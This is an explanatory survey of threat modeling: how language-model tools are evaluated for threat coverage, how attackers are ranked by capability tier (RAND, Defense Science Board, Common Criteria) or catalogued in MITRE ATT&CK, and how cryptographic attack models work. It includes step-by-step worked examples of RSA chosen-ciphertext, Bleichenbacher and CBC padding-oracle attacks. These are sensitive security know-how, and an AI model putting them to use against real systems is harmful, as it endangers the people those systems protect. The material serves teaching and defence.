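| Vulnerabilities covered | AzureGoat (7) | VulnBank (63) | Total (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 39 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, least documentation | 7 | 46 | 53 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA, best result | 7 | 58 | 65 (93%) |

The best result on VulnBank merges the output of two configurations, one given more project documentation than the other, so 76% is a fairer comparison with a single run of Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities that involve VulnBank's AI customer-support feature. Even among the other 53, it covered only 35, while ThreMoLIA's merged result covered 48.

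Coverage is a form of recall, so a tool can raise it by listing more threats. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives because, they argued, a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. The length of the list still matters to a developer who has to read all of it. GPT-5's training data might also have included the two applications. The researchers renamed both to reduce that risk, but the model might still have recognized their designs. The result is promising, but it comes from two applications, and the researchers also built the tool that performed best.

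Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, tested a language-model system against a human-written threat model from a library published by OWASP, a software security organization. The system wrote its own list of threats from a description of the application, without seeing the 11 threats in the original. Its list fully covered five of the 11 and partly covered the other six, so its recall is 45% if only full matches count and 100% if partial matches also count. In one partial match, the system split the takeover of a control system into several narrower threats, such as privilege escalation and tampering with audit logs. Whether that counts as finding the original threat is a judgment call, and with only 11 threats, a few such calls can change recall substantially.

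They also tested whether a threat model improves the software built from it, using an AI coding agent in place of developers. The agent wrote a tennis court booking system three times under each of three conditions, and each version was checked with 221 hidden tests. Typically 50 tests failed when the agent had no explicit security requirements, 42 when it had a general security standard, and 36 when it had a security model written for that application. This is only one small application, but failed tests are closer to what developers care about than a count of threats is.

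### Attack trees written and graded by language models

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that generates threats and attack trees from an application's source code. On seven sample applications, it produced 84 threats and 100 trees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats scored 0.63 and the trees 0.64, between "acceptable" and "good". The system also matches each attack step to a technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, but only 29% of the matches were defensible. For example, one step in a tree was that an insider already had access permissions, and the system matched it to a technique for running code.

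A single request to the same language model did better on threats (0.71) and technique matching (0.63) but slightly worse on trees (0.59). It was also much less thorough, averaging 87 attack steps per application compared with about 240.

Three language-model raters did the grading, and a fourth model could confirm or lower their scores. Human experts could review the grades, but the published scores don't depend on that review. The raters used the same family of models as the system they were grading. A judge from another family graded a sample of the work and was within one grade of the raters on 98% of the quality ratings. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, though both families could still overlook the same threats. Recall can't be measured without a reference list of threats. The raters did score "completeness", but a threat that both the writer and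 the raters missed would not have lowered that score. The experiments by Adamov and Leo and their colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Threats on nobody's list

Every recall figure above compares an analyst's list with threats that somebody already knew about. Even the vulnerable applications contain only the flaws their builders knew how to put in. In van Oorschot's example, a thief used a victim's trading account to push up the price of shares the thief owned. If the reference list for that account contained only cash withdrawals and transfers, an analyst who listed those two would have a recall of 100% and still miss the theft. An analyst who also listed the share-price scheme would have the same recall and, under the Leuven grading rule, lower precision.

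To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to record a system's threat model and compare it with the attacks that followed. None of these studies did that, and even a long follow-up would miss attacks that nobody detected. The Dutch interviews came closest. Participants said that threat modeling before a purchase had later prevented a particular ransomware attack.

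## Should an attacker be described by resources or by past attacks?

A bank can prepare for an attacker who has $1 million and six months to spend, or for the attacks that criminals have already carried out on other banks. The first approach puts the attacker in a *capability tier*, a rank based on money, skill, time and access. The second relies on catalogs of recorded attacks. Engineers may disagree about what an attacker in a given tier can do, whereas a recorded attack is specific enough to test a defense against. However, catalogs leave out attacks that nobody has tried or noticed yet, which a tier can include.

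### Burglars and chip thieves

Robert Barnard's 1988 book on intrusion detection described four burglars, whom Shostack includes in a collection of attacker lists. Derek is a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs. Charlie is a cat burglar with seven convictions. Bruno, a "gentleman criminal", steals art. Abdurrahman leads a cell of militants with weapons training and technical support from a small government. An alarm company can use the list to check which of them a given sensor would stop.

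The characters are easy to picture, but the list doesn't specify what each can do. Shostack warns that teams end up arguing about, for example, whether their terrorist has a state sponsor and access to government laboratories. He adds that many projects have failed because such models are hard to create.

More skilled attackers don't always have stronger motives, either. Between 1999 and 2003, Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft sorted FBI data on cyberattacks by motivation and skill, and used the results to describe eight imaginary attackers. One is a computer technician with basic programming knowledge who attacks her local library's website over a 25-cent late fee. She would rank near the bottom of any scale of resources, but the library still has to deal with her.

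In 1991, IBM researchers divided the people who might attack security chips into three classes. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, quote the definitions:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialized training, potential access to most of the system, and often advanced instruments.
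- Class III, funded organizations, can assemble teams of specialists, buy the best tools, and recruit Class II attackers.

Anderson and Kuhn found that outsiders could do more than this scheme implies. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars, but low-budget attackers could rent time on one. Students sometimes used professional laboratories for their projects. Anderson and Kuhn needed only $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy to expose a smartcard's chip and keep it working.

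"Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) argues that the critical question is whether the attacker can be alone with the device. Banks check customers' PINs with a computer inside a protective case. A service engineer could disable the protection on one visit and take the secret keys on the next, so banks keep the computer under observation and control service visits. A pay-TV pirate can take a smartcard home and get another if he ruins it. The engineer and the pirate might have the same skills and budget, but only the pirate can work undisturbed.

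### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

In 2013 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, ranked attackers by how they obtain the weaknesses they exploit. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* defines six tiers:

| Tier | Attacker |
|---|---|
| I | Uses malicious code that other people wrote |
| II | Writes tools to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities |
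| III | Uses malicious code nobody has seen before, often to steal data and sell it |
| IV | Works in an organized, well-funded criminal or state team that discovers new vulnerabilities |
| V | A state that plants vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | A state that combines hacking with all its other military and intelligence capabilities, and does so at scale |

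The task force judged that well-executed defenses could stop attackers in Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military would need to limit the damage from successful attacks as well as fix known vulnerabilities. The task force considered a full defense against Tiers V and VI impossible and recommended adding deterrence. According to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013), attackers in these two tiers could invest billions of dollars and many years, which only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, were able to do.

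The task force used the ranking to help decide where to spend money. It thought that protecting every military system against the top tiers was "neither feasible nor affordable", so it proposed isolating a small part of the force, such as 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, and protecting it to the highest standard.

A defender often can't tell which tier an attack came from. The task force noted that top-tier states use the simplest method that works, both to save their best techniques and to hide among ordinary criminals. It classed mass phishing e-mails as a Tier I threat, but a Tier VI intelligence service could send them too. States may also hire criminal groups and lend them better tools, which moves a middle-tier group up the scale.

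Tiers V and VI differ mainly in scale. The task force conceded that an attacker with Tier VI methods and enough time could get into almost any target. Such operations are slow and expensive, and only a Tier VI state can run many at once.

### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, score each attack rather than the attacker. They assign points for five factors, and the total, called the *attack potential*, measures the effort the attack requires.

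Suppose an electronic door lock keeps a master key on a chip, and an evaluator finds a way to read it. With the point table in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology, the score could look like this:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted design documents | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy access to a lock | 1 |
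| Equipment | Specialized | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A total of 0 to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", and 20 to 24 "high". This attack is within reach of an attacker with moderate potential, so the lock qualifies as resistant only up to enhanced-basic. If the attack required several custom-built instruments, equipment would score 9 instead of 4, raising the total to 23. The lock could then qualify as resistant to attackers with moderate potential, provided the evaluator had not missed an easier attack.

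Now suppose the expert publishes full instructions. Although the lock is unchanged, a layman with the same equipment could follow them and open it in a day, for a score of 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, which is basic.

The total also depends on who is attacking. Critical design information, the most closely guarded kind, adds 11 points because outsiders struggle to get it. The lock's designers already have it, so an attack rated high for an outsider could be rated basic or enhanced-basic for one of them.

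### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out a scale for companies that develop advanced AI. Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns during training, and a thief who copies them can run the system without the developer's restrictions. The research institute interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

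| Level | The operation is comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, and insiders |
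| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each budget is for a single operation. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have help that the budgets don't include, such as legal cover and a government's ability to intercept communications.

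These figures prevent some of the arguments that Shostack describes, because a team that plans for OC3 has already agreed on ten people and $1 million. But RAND points out that cost can mislead. An analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to break into the Chrome browser. A state that already has one can reuse it for far less than a criminal would spend to get one.

The scale also fits insiders poorly. RAND says each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, yet a disgruntled researcher at OC3 may have less money and hacking skill than a professional at OC2. RAND put insiders beside criminal syndicates because a company has to invest about as much to stop either. OC3 therefore partly measures the defense required. A company could stop the syndicate and still be vulnerable to the researcher.

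For each level, RAND defined a matching security level (SL), a set of measures meant to stop attackers of that capacity. SL1 through SL4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of their operations. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND asked experts to rate 38 methods of attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each kind of attacker. A rating estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company, so it doesn't show how safe the company is over a year. RAND says the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 operations targeted the same company and each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 −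 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 through OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Few people have seen a top state operation as an attacker or a defender, and those who have can rarely discuss it.

### Catalogs of recorded attacks

MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of what attackers do after choosing a target, and especially after breaking in. Its *tactics* are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as stealing credentials. A *technique* is a way of achieving one of these goals, such as brute force, and a *sub-technique* is a more specific version, such as guessing passwords. Entries are based on evidence, mostly from public reports, that real attackers have used these methods, and they list the groups and software involved.

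The version of October 13, 2026, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), covers company networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems:

| | Company networks | Mobile | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Techniques | 227 | 78 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 47 | 26 |
| Attacker groups | 178 | 20 | 14 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 |

MITRE also created two related catalogs. CAPEC describes general attack patterns, such as typing database commands into a web form, and suits developers who want to avoid building in the weaknesses these attacks exploit. ATLAS applies ATT&CK's format to attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data.

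A security team can use ATT&CK to measure its *coverage*, the share of techniques it can detect or block. The team imitates each technique on its own network and records whether its tools detect or block it. The catalog for company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, 706 in total, so a team that detects 353 of them has 50% coverage. A bank might count only the techniques of groups known to attack banks. If those groups use 80 techniques and the bank detects 60, its coverage against them is 75%.

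These percentages can overstate how well a team is protected. An attacker can carry out one technique in many ways, and a tool that catches one of them may miss the others. A team's score can also change when its defenses haven't. In April 2026 MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", so a team can't directly compare its scores by tactic from before and after the split. The October version restored a technique, last included in version 11, for delivering malicious phone apps.

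The attacker's freedom to choose techniques matters even more. Suppose an intrusion requires ten techniques, and the defender detects half of all techniques. If the attacker picked at random, his chance of avoiding detection would be about 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. An attacker who knows the defender's gaps would choose all ten from the undetected half, if enough of those suit the target, and set off no alarms.

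### Attacks that nobody reported

A technique can enter ATT&CK only after somebody detects and reports it. According to RAND, most attacks by states and other highly capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate the most advanced attackers.

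The Defense Science Board's point about hiding makes this worse. If a top state breaks in with a phishing e-mail because phishing is enough, the public record will show a phishing attack. A defender who reads that record learns how the state behaves against weak targets, but not what it would do to a target that stops phishing.

RAND's own list of attack methods used a looser rule. It accepted a method if there was public evidence that it had succeeded in the real world, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in secret. This lets in attacks that ATT&CK would miss, but outsiders can't check the secret ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to 44 attack methods to help protect AI research ideas, and they warn that even the longer list is not exhaustive.

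### The attacker who could not be tested

The designers of LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) tried to use records of past attacks to describe an attacker nobody had yet encountered. LOCKSS preserves academic journals on cheap computers at libraries, about 50 of them when the designers described their work. The computers compare their copies over the Internet and repair any damage. The first version of the protocol was vulnerable to several attacks. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues looked for an existing assessment of attackers to guide the redesign, found none, and wrote their own in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*.

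Rosenthal and colleagues started from data on Internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from one vulnerable computer to another. The Code Red worm had infected more than 350,000 machines, and at least a third of them were still infected a month later. If 30% of 350,000 machines work for an attacker for one month, he gets 350,000 × 0.3 ÷ 12 = 8,750 machine-years of computing. Including the smaller number that stay infected for three months, they estimated a total on the order of 10,000 machine-years. That was about 35 times the effort that won a 1999 contest to break a message encrypted with DES, then a widely used cipher.

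Attackers had so far used networks of worm-infected machines for crude floods of traffic, so a catalog of past attacks would have listed only those floods. Rosenthal and colleagues saw that a worm's author could just as easily program it to attack a particular system, and they assumed that someone would use one against the libraries.

Besides enormous computing power, their adversary had five other capabilities:

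- pretending to be any number of different users
- coordinating all those identities instantly, with the help of spies among the honest users
- eavesdropping and forging messages
- exploiting flaws shared by many machines
- finding out secrets

They cited a survey on the last of these, in which most commuters questioned at a London station would supposedly reveal their password for a ballpoint pen. They then quantified the capabilities. The adversary can use 1,000,000 machines for 100 hours or 100,000 machines for 100 days, and can hide behind 1,000,000 Internet addresses. He can also eavesdrop on 10% of the system's machines for 100 days and break 100 DES keys.

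They conceded that a real attacker would have trouble doing all this. Rival attackers would want the same infected machines, for example. But they thought a designer had to plan for the worst case.

A separate list described the attacker's intentions. A "Stealth" attacker wants to corrupt the journals without being noticed, while an "Attrition" attacker wants to shut the system down. A "Thief" wants its services or information, and a "Spy" wants to know who uses it. A "Nuisance" attacker sets off alarms until the librarians ignore them, which may help another attacker. Some of these goals conflict. A Stealth attacker, for example, can't use a million machines in a way that raises an alarm.

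This adversary is much better defined than the "strong" attacker on Android phones that Do and colleagues criticized, but it was too powerful to test against. Rosenthal and colleagues calculated that nobody could afford to stage or even simulate an attack of this size, so no library could have credible evidence that the system would survive one. They gave up on providing that evidence and tried to make the system fail slowly, by limiting how fast the computers could act and accept newcomers, and by raising alarms so that people could step in before the damage was complete. They also recommended at least four independently written versions of the software, so that a flaw in one would expose only about a quarter of the machines.

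Their method seems to me the best available way to describe an attacker, because a critic can check the source of each number. If worms get larger, or infected machines get repaired sooner, someone can redo the calculation. The weak point is the step from floods to a targeted attack, which rested on judgment and could not have come from a catalog of past attacks.

### What AI does to the tiers

Ranking attackers by their resources assumes that skill is scarce. Software was weakening that assumption even before AI. The Defense Science Board reported that criminals could buy attack kits for $40 to $4,000, and that low-tier attackers used sophisticated tools that others had developed and exposed. An AI system that plans and carries out attacks could supply judgment as well as tools.

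The attack on the door lock scored 18 points under the Common Criteria, 6 of them for requiring an expert. If an AI model gave a layman the expert's skill, the score would fall to 12, and the rating would drop from moderate to enhanced-basic. If it also cut the time from three weeks to a day, the score would be 8, which is basic. The attacker would still need the design documents, the equipment and access to a lock, so an AI model that can't obtain those can't lower the score any further.

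RAND's OC3 level covers operations comparable to the work of ten professionals over several months, but it doesn't require ten people. If one person with AI agents could match that team, the operation would count as OC3 even if it cost $10,000. The definition would stay the same, but many more people could carry out OC3 operations. A company that chose SL2 because it expected no criminal syndicate to bother attacking it might have to reconsider.

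The shift is probably smaller for OC4 and OC5 attackers, at the top of the scale. They rely on spies, physical access and state infrastructure built up over decades, which software doesn't easily replace. AI also gives attackers new ways in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistant, if it can read the whole codebase, might show restricted research to an employee who isn't cleared for it.

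Catalogs record attackers' use of AI only after it has happened. ATT&CK's October 2026 version added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that use AI or target it. These entries show that attackers have begun using AI, but they don't measure how much expertise or time it saved them, which a defender needs to know to revise a tier.

### Which attackers do AI developers claim to stop?

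Several AI companies have published policies that require stronger protection for more capable models. RAND offered its levels as a common vocabulary for discussing these policies, but a company's own categories may not match them exactly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, required its ASL-3 security measures to protect model weights from attackers including organized criminals and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that specifically target the company. In RAND's terms, ASL-3 left out the targeted state operations typical of OC4 and OC5. It also left out part of OC3, because RAND counts insiders there, so describing ASL-3 as protection against OC3 would have overstated it.

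Claims to meet the higher security levels would be difficult to fulfill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who discuss protecting research ideas rather than model weights, think AI companies could begin on the first three levels now and may already have most of the measures for the lowest two. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, where protection requires limiting connectivity and preventing operators from freely changing the software.

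## What may the attacker of a cipher ask for?

Cryptographers describe an attacker mainly by which messages he can read and which ones he can get somebody to encrypt or decrypt for him. His resources matter less, because the designer assumes only that he can't do an infeasible amount of computing. An encryption scheme uses a key to turn a message, the *plaintext*, into a *ciphertext*, and an *attack model* states what the attacker may ask for while he tries to undo this. The five standard models are ordered by strength, so an attacker in a stronger model can do everything that one in a weaker model can.

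### Five rungs

In a *ciphertext-only* attack, the attacker has only intercepted ciphertexts, though he usually knows what language the messages were written in. Careless use of the cipher helps him. In the early 1940s, the Japanese navy disguised its code by adding numbers from printed tables. According to a Department of Defense history of the Battle of Midway, reusing those tables made the code more vulnerable. Even so, American codebreakers could read only 10% to 15% of it before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

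In a *known-plaintext* attack, the attacker also has the plaintext of some of the ciphertexts. German stations in the Second World War sent weather reports in predictable wording, so British codebreakers could often guess part of a message and test possible settings of the Enigma cipher machine against the guess.

In a *chosen-plaintext* attack, the attacker picks messages and sees them encrypted. In the spring of 1942, Japanese messages mentioned a coming attack on "AF", which the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor believed was Midway Island. According to the NSA, the codebreakers' chief, Joseph Rochefort, and an analyst, Jasper Holmes, devised a test in which the garrison on Midway would send an unencrypted report of trouble with its water supply. Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* describes the report as an urgent message to naval headquarters in Honolulu.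 The Japanese overheard it, and one of their own coded messages soon reported that AF was short of water. The Americans had chosen the subject of a Japanese message, though not its exact words, and had confirmed that AF meant Midway.

In a chosen-plaintext attack on a public-key system such as RSA, the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into encrypting messages for him. The encryption key is published, so he can encrypt whatever he likes on his own computer.

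In a *chosen-ciphertext* attack, he can also have ciphertexts of his choice decrypted, but only until he receives the one he wants to read. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an imaginary intruder who can use a colleague's computer only over lunch, before the target message arrives. In an *adaptive chosen-ciphertext* attack, he keeps his access after seeing the target and can base each request on the answers so far. He may not submit the target itself, since decrypting it would reveal the message. The service that answers his requests is called an *oracle*.

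### A guessing game

The attack model does not specify what counts as a break. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives two plausible definitions of security that are too weak. If a scheme counts as secure when nobody can work out the key, then one that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would qualify. If it counts as secure when nobody can recover the whole plaintext, then one that encrypts only the second half of each message would qualify.

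The usual definition avoids both problems by asking for much less from the attacker. He plays a game against a challenger:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger picks b, either 0 or 1, at random and returns the encryption of m_b.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was. Call his guess b′.

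The messages must have the same length because a ciphertext usually reveals how long its plaintext is. If the attacker can extract any useful fact from a ciphertext, he can choose two messages that differ in that fact and do better than a coin flip. The *advantage* measures how much better:

Adv = |2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1|

Pure guessing gives an advantage of 0, and an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. One who is always wrong has an advantage of 1, because he could reverse his answers and always be right. The definition varies slightly between papers. *Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) uses this formula without the absolute value, while *Towards Provably Secure Encrypted Control Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) uses |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|, which is half as large.

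A scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient attacker has a *negligible* advantage, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the security parameter k (roughly, the key length) grows. The three common versions of the game differ only in which decryptions the attacker may request. IND stands for indistinguishability, CPA for chosen-plaintext attack and CCA for chosen-ciphertext attack.

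| Version | Decryptions before the challenge | Decryptions after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | None | None |
| IND-CCA1 | Any | None |
| IND-CCA2 | Any | Any except the challenge itself |

Even the weakest version, IND-CPA, rules out *deterministic* public-key schemes, in which a given message always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker submits two different messages, encrypts both himself with the public key, and compares the results with the challenge. Exactly one will match, because two messages with the same ciphertext could not both decrypt correctly. He wins every time, so his advantage is 1. Under such a scheme, an eavesdropper could read an encrypted yes-or-no ballot in the same way. Any public-key scheme that satisfies IND-CPA must therefore use fresh randomness each time it encrypts.

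### Doubling a secret

Textbook RSA is deterministic, so it fails IND-CPA, and it fails more severely under the strongest attack model. With the public key n = 3233 and e = 17, the sender encrypts a number m by raising it to the 17th power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 3233. The secret m = 65 becomes c = 2790.

The attacker has 2790 and may not ask for its decryption. He calculates 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752 and multiplies:

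2790 × 1752 mod 3233 = 3017

He then asks the oracle to decrypt 3017, which is allowed because it is a different ciphertext. Since 2¹⁷ × m¹⁷ = (2m)¹⁷, he has encrypted twice the secret without knowing the secret itself. The oracle returns 130, so the secret is 65.

An oracle's owner might notice that 130 is related to a real secret. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) describes the general version, in which the attacker multiplies the ciphertext by sᵉ for a random s so that the request looks unrelated to the secret. He then divides the answer by s (modulo n) to get the secret.

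### Error messages as oracles

Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack by learning one bit per request. Many people had regarded such attacks as a theoretical weakness because, in practice, nobody was likely to decrypt strangers' ciphertexts and hand back the results.

The standard he attacked, PKCS #1, adds structure to a message before encrypting it with RSA. The block begins with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 00 and then the message. The random bytes stop an attacker from confirming a guess at the message by encrypting it. The structure also seems to defeat the multiplying trick, because an altered ciphertext will rarely decrypt to a correctly formatted block, and the receiver will reject any that doesn't.

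But the attacker also learns from the rejection. In SSL 3.0, which protected web traffic at the time, the browser sent the server a secret encrypted this way, and the server returned an error if the format was wrong. If the server accepted a ciphertext that the attacker had multiplied by sᵉ, he knew that s times the secret, modulo n, began with 00 02 and so fell within a known range.

Suppose a server using the tiny key from before, with n = 3233, accepts only numbers from 200 to 299, and the secret is 268. The attacker knows the secret is one of 100 numbers, because the server accepted the original ciphertext. He multiplies the secret by 11, then 12, then 13, and the server accepts only the last. So 13 times the secret must lie between 3233 + 200 and 3233 + 299, which leaves 265 to 271. He tries 37 next, and the server accepts it, leaving 268, 269 and 270. Four requests have eliminated 97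 of the 100 candidates, and the server has never revealed a decrypted number.

With a 1,024-bit key, a random doctored ciphertext has at least a 0.18 × 2⁻¹⁶ chance of being accepted, or about 1 in 364,000. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attacker must find about three acceptances at that rate, which takes around 1.1 million requests. The attacker can then choose multipliers that are more likely to succeed, so each halving of the remaining range takes only about 11 requests, and the 1,024 halvings add about 11,000. In Bleichenbacher's experiments on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, against an oracle he had written himself, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million ciphertexts.

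Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. One tested only the format. Another made further checks but returned different errors for different failures, which was just as useful to an attacker. The third leaked no information.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a similar leak in encryption that uses a single shared key. The sender fills up the rest of a message's last block with padding, which is one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. In CBC mode, the receiver decrypts each block to an intermediate value, then XORs it with the previous ciphertext block to get the plaintext. XOR is an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated.

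The attacker replaces the previous block with one of his own and tries different values for its last byte until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted block then almost certainly ends in 1. If the server accepted 87, the last byte of the intermediate value is 87 XOR 1 = 86. If the genuine previous block ended in 19, the real plaintext ended in 86 XOR 19 = 69, the code for the letter E. He then makes the decrypted block end in 2 and searches for the byte before it. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 1,024.

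The success of this attack depended on how the protocol handled padding errors. TLS, the successor to SSL, ended the session after a padding error, so the attacker could test only one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right about the last byte. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent its padding errors as unencrypted warnings and usually kept the session open, so the attacker could keep testing guesses.

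### Closing the oracle

Bleichenbacher recommended *plaintext-aware* encryption, in which nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing its plaintext. A decryption oracle would then give the attacker nothing new. Version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted such a scheme, OAEP. But in 2001 James Manger attacked a version of it using either the time decryption took to fail or the type of error returned.

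For shared-key encryption, Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for *authenticated encryption*, which lets the receiver detect any ciphertext that the sender did not create. Vaudenay stressed that the receiver must check authenticity before looking at the padding. TLS checked the padding first, and Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe the years of patches that followed. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, replaced CBC mode with authenticated encryption. It also stopped using RSA to send keys, because *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains that Bleichenbacher's attack exploited this feature.

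ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a shared key that should withstand quantum computers, is designed to meet the strongest definition, IND-CCA2. NIST, the US standards agency, published it as FIPS 203 in August 2024. ML-KEM builds on an encryption scheme that is meant to satisfy only IND-CPA and that NIST forbids anyone to use by itself. The sender encrypts a random value and derives all the other random choices in the encryption from that value and the public key. The receiver can therefore decrypt the ciphertext, encrypt the result again, and check that it gets the same ciphertext back. If an attacker has altered the ciphertext, the check fails, and the receiver computes a random-looking key from the ciphertext and a stored secret instead of sending an error. The attacker then can't tell from the output that the check failed. This is supposed to give IND-CCA2 security, provided that the software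 doesn't reveal the failure in some other way, such as by taking longer.

### What are the proofs worth?

That proviso concerns *side channels*, which are leaks from the equipment or software that carries out the encryption, such as its timing, power use or error messages. As *Towards Provably Secure Encrypted Control Using Homomorphic Encryption* notes, security proofs generally leave such attacks out. (Proofs about whole communication protocols often go further and assume the cipher is perfect.)

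In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined authentication with CBC encryption was secure, and he assured users that current implementations were safe. His proof omitted the padding. In 2003 Canvel and three colleagues, including Vaudenay, used padding errors to recover plaintext from TLS. TLS 1.1 then made the server keep processing a message after finding bad padding and reject it later. This left a small timing difference, which the designers thought too small to exploit. In 2011 three researchers proved TLS 1.1 secure on the assumption that a rejection doesn't reveal its cause. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson exploited the timing difference. Neither proof contained a mathematical error, but the attackers used an oracle that the models left out.

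Koblitz and Menezes had been making this kind of complaint for years. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. They agree that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, but like van Oorschot, they object to how people read them. A proof's result depends on how its authors describe the protocol, what they allow the attacker to do, and which mathematical problems they assume to be hard.

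In their example from Bluetooth, the short-range radio standard, a security proof described the protocol incorrectly. To agree on a key, two devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and their owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved one version of this secure. His proof assumed that the six digits depended on the whole points, but in the standard they depended only on the first coordinates. Nine years later Biham and Neumann changed the second coordinates in transit. The displays still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

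Goldreich had answered the first paper in 2006, after it appeared online, and called its claims "utterly wrong". He argues that a designer's intuition about likely attacks is worth very little, because the attacker acts after the design is finished and does what the designer did not expect. He thinks designers can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing ability, and that everything else calls for exact definitions and rigorous proofs. When a "proven" scheme fails because the definition was too weak, he blames the definition. He also points out that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived and later harmed real systems. SSL supports his point, since it turned out to need protection against these attacks that looked excessive in 1995.

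Both sides agree that definitions matter most, but Koblitz and Menezes doubt that anyone can write one that covers side channels. One approach assumes that at most some fraction of the key leaks, such as half of it. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could guarantee that for a real device, since leakage depends on how the device was built and how close the attacker can get. A countermeasure against one attack can also help another. Adding dummy steps hides the timing of an operation, but an attacker who causes faults in the chip can find the dummy steps, because a fault there doesn't change the output. They conclude that engineers have to deal with side channels case by case.

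The two sides also disagree about the *random oracle model*, in which a proof treats a hash function (a public formula that scrambles data into a short fingerprint) as if it were perfectly random. Koblitz and Menezes think this has a better record than some other idealizations. Goldreich would abolish it as a basis for security claims, because he thinks security in the model is no evidence of security outside it. The dispute matters because the standard proofs for OAEP and ML-KEM depend on random oracles.

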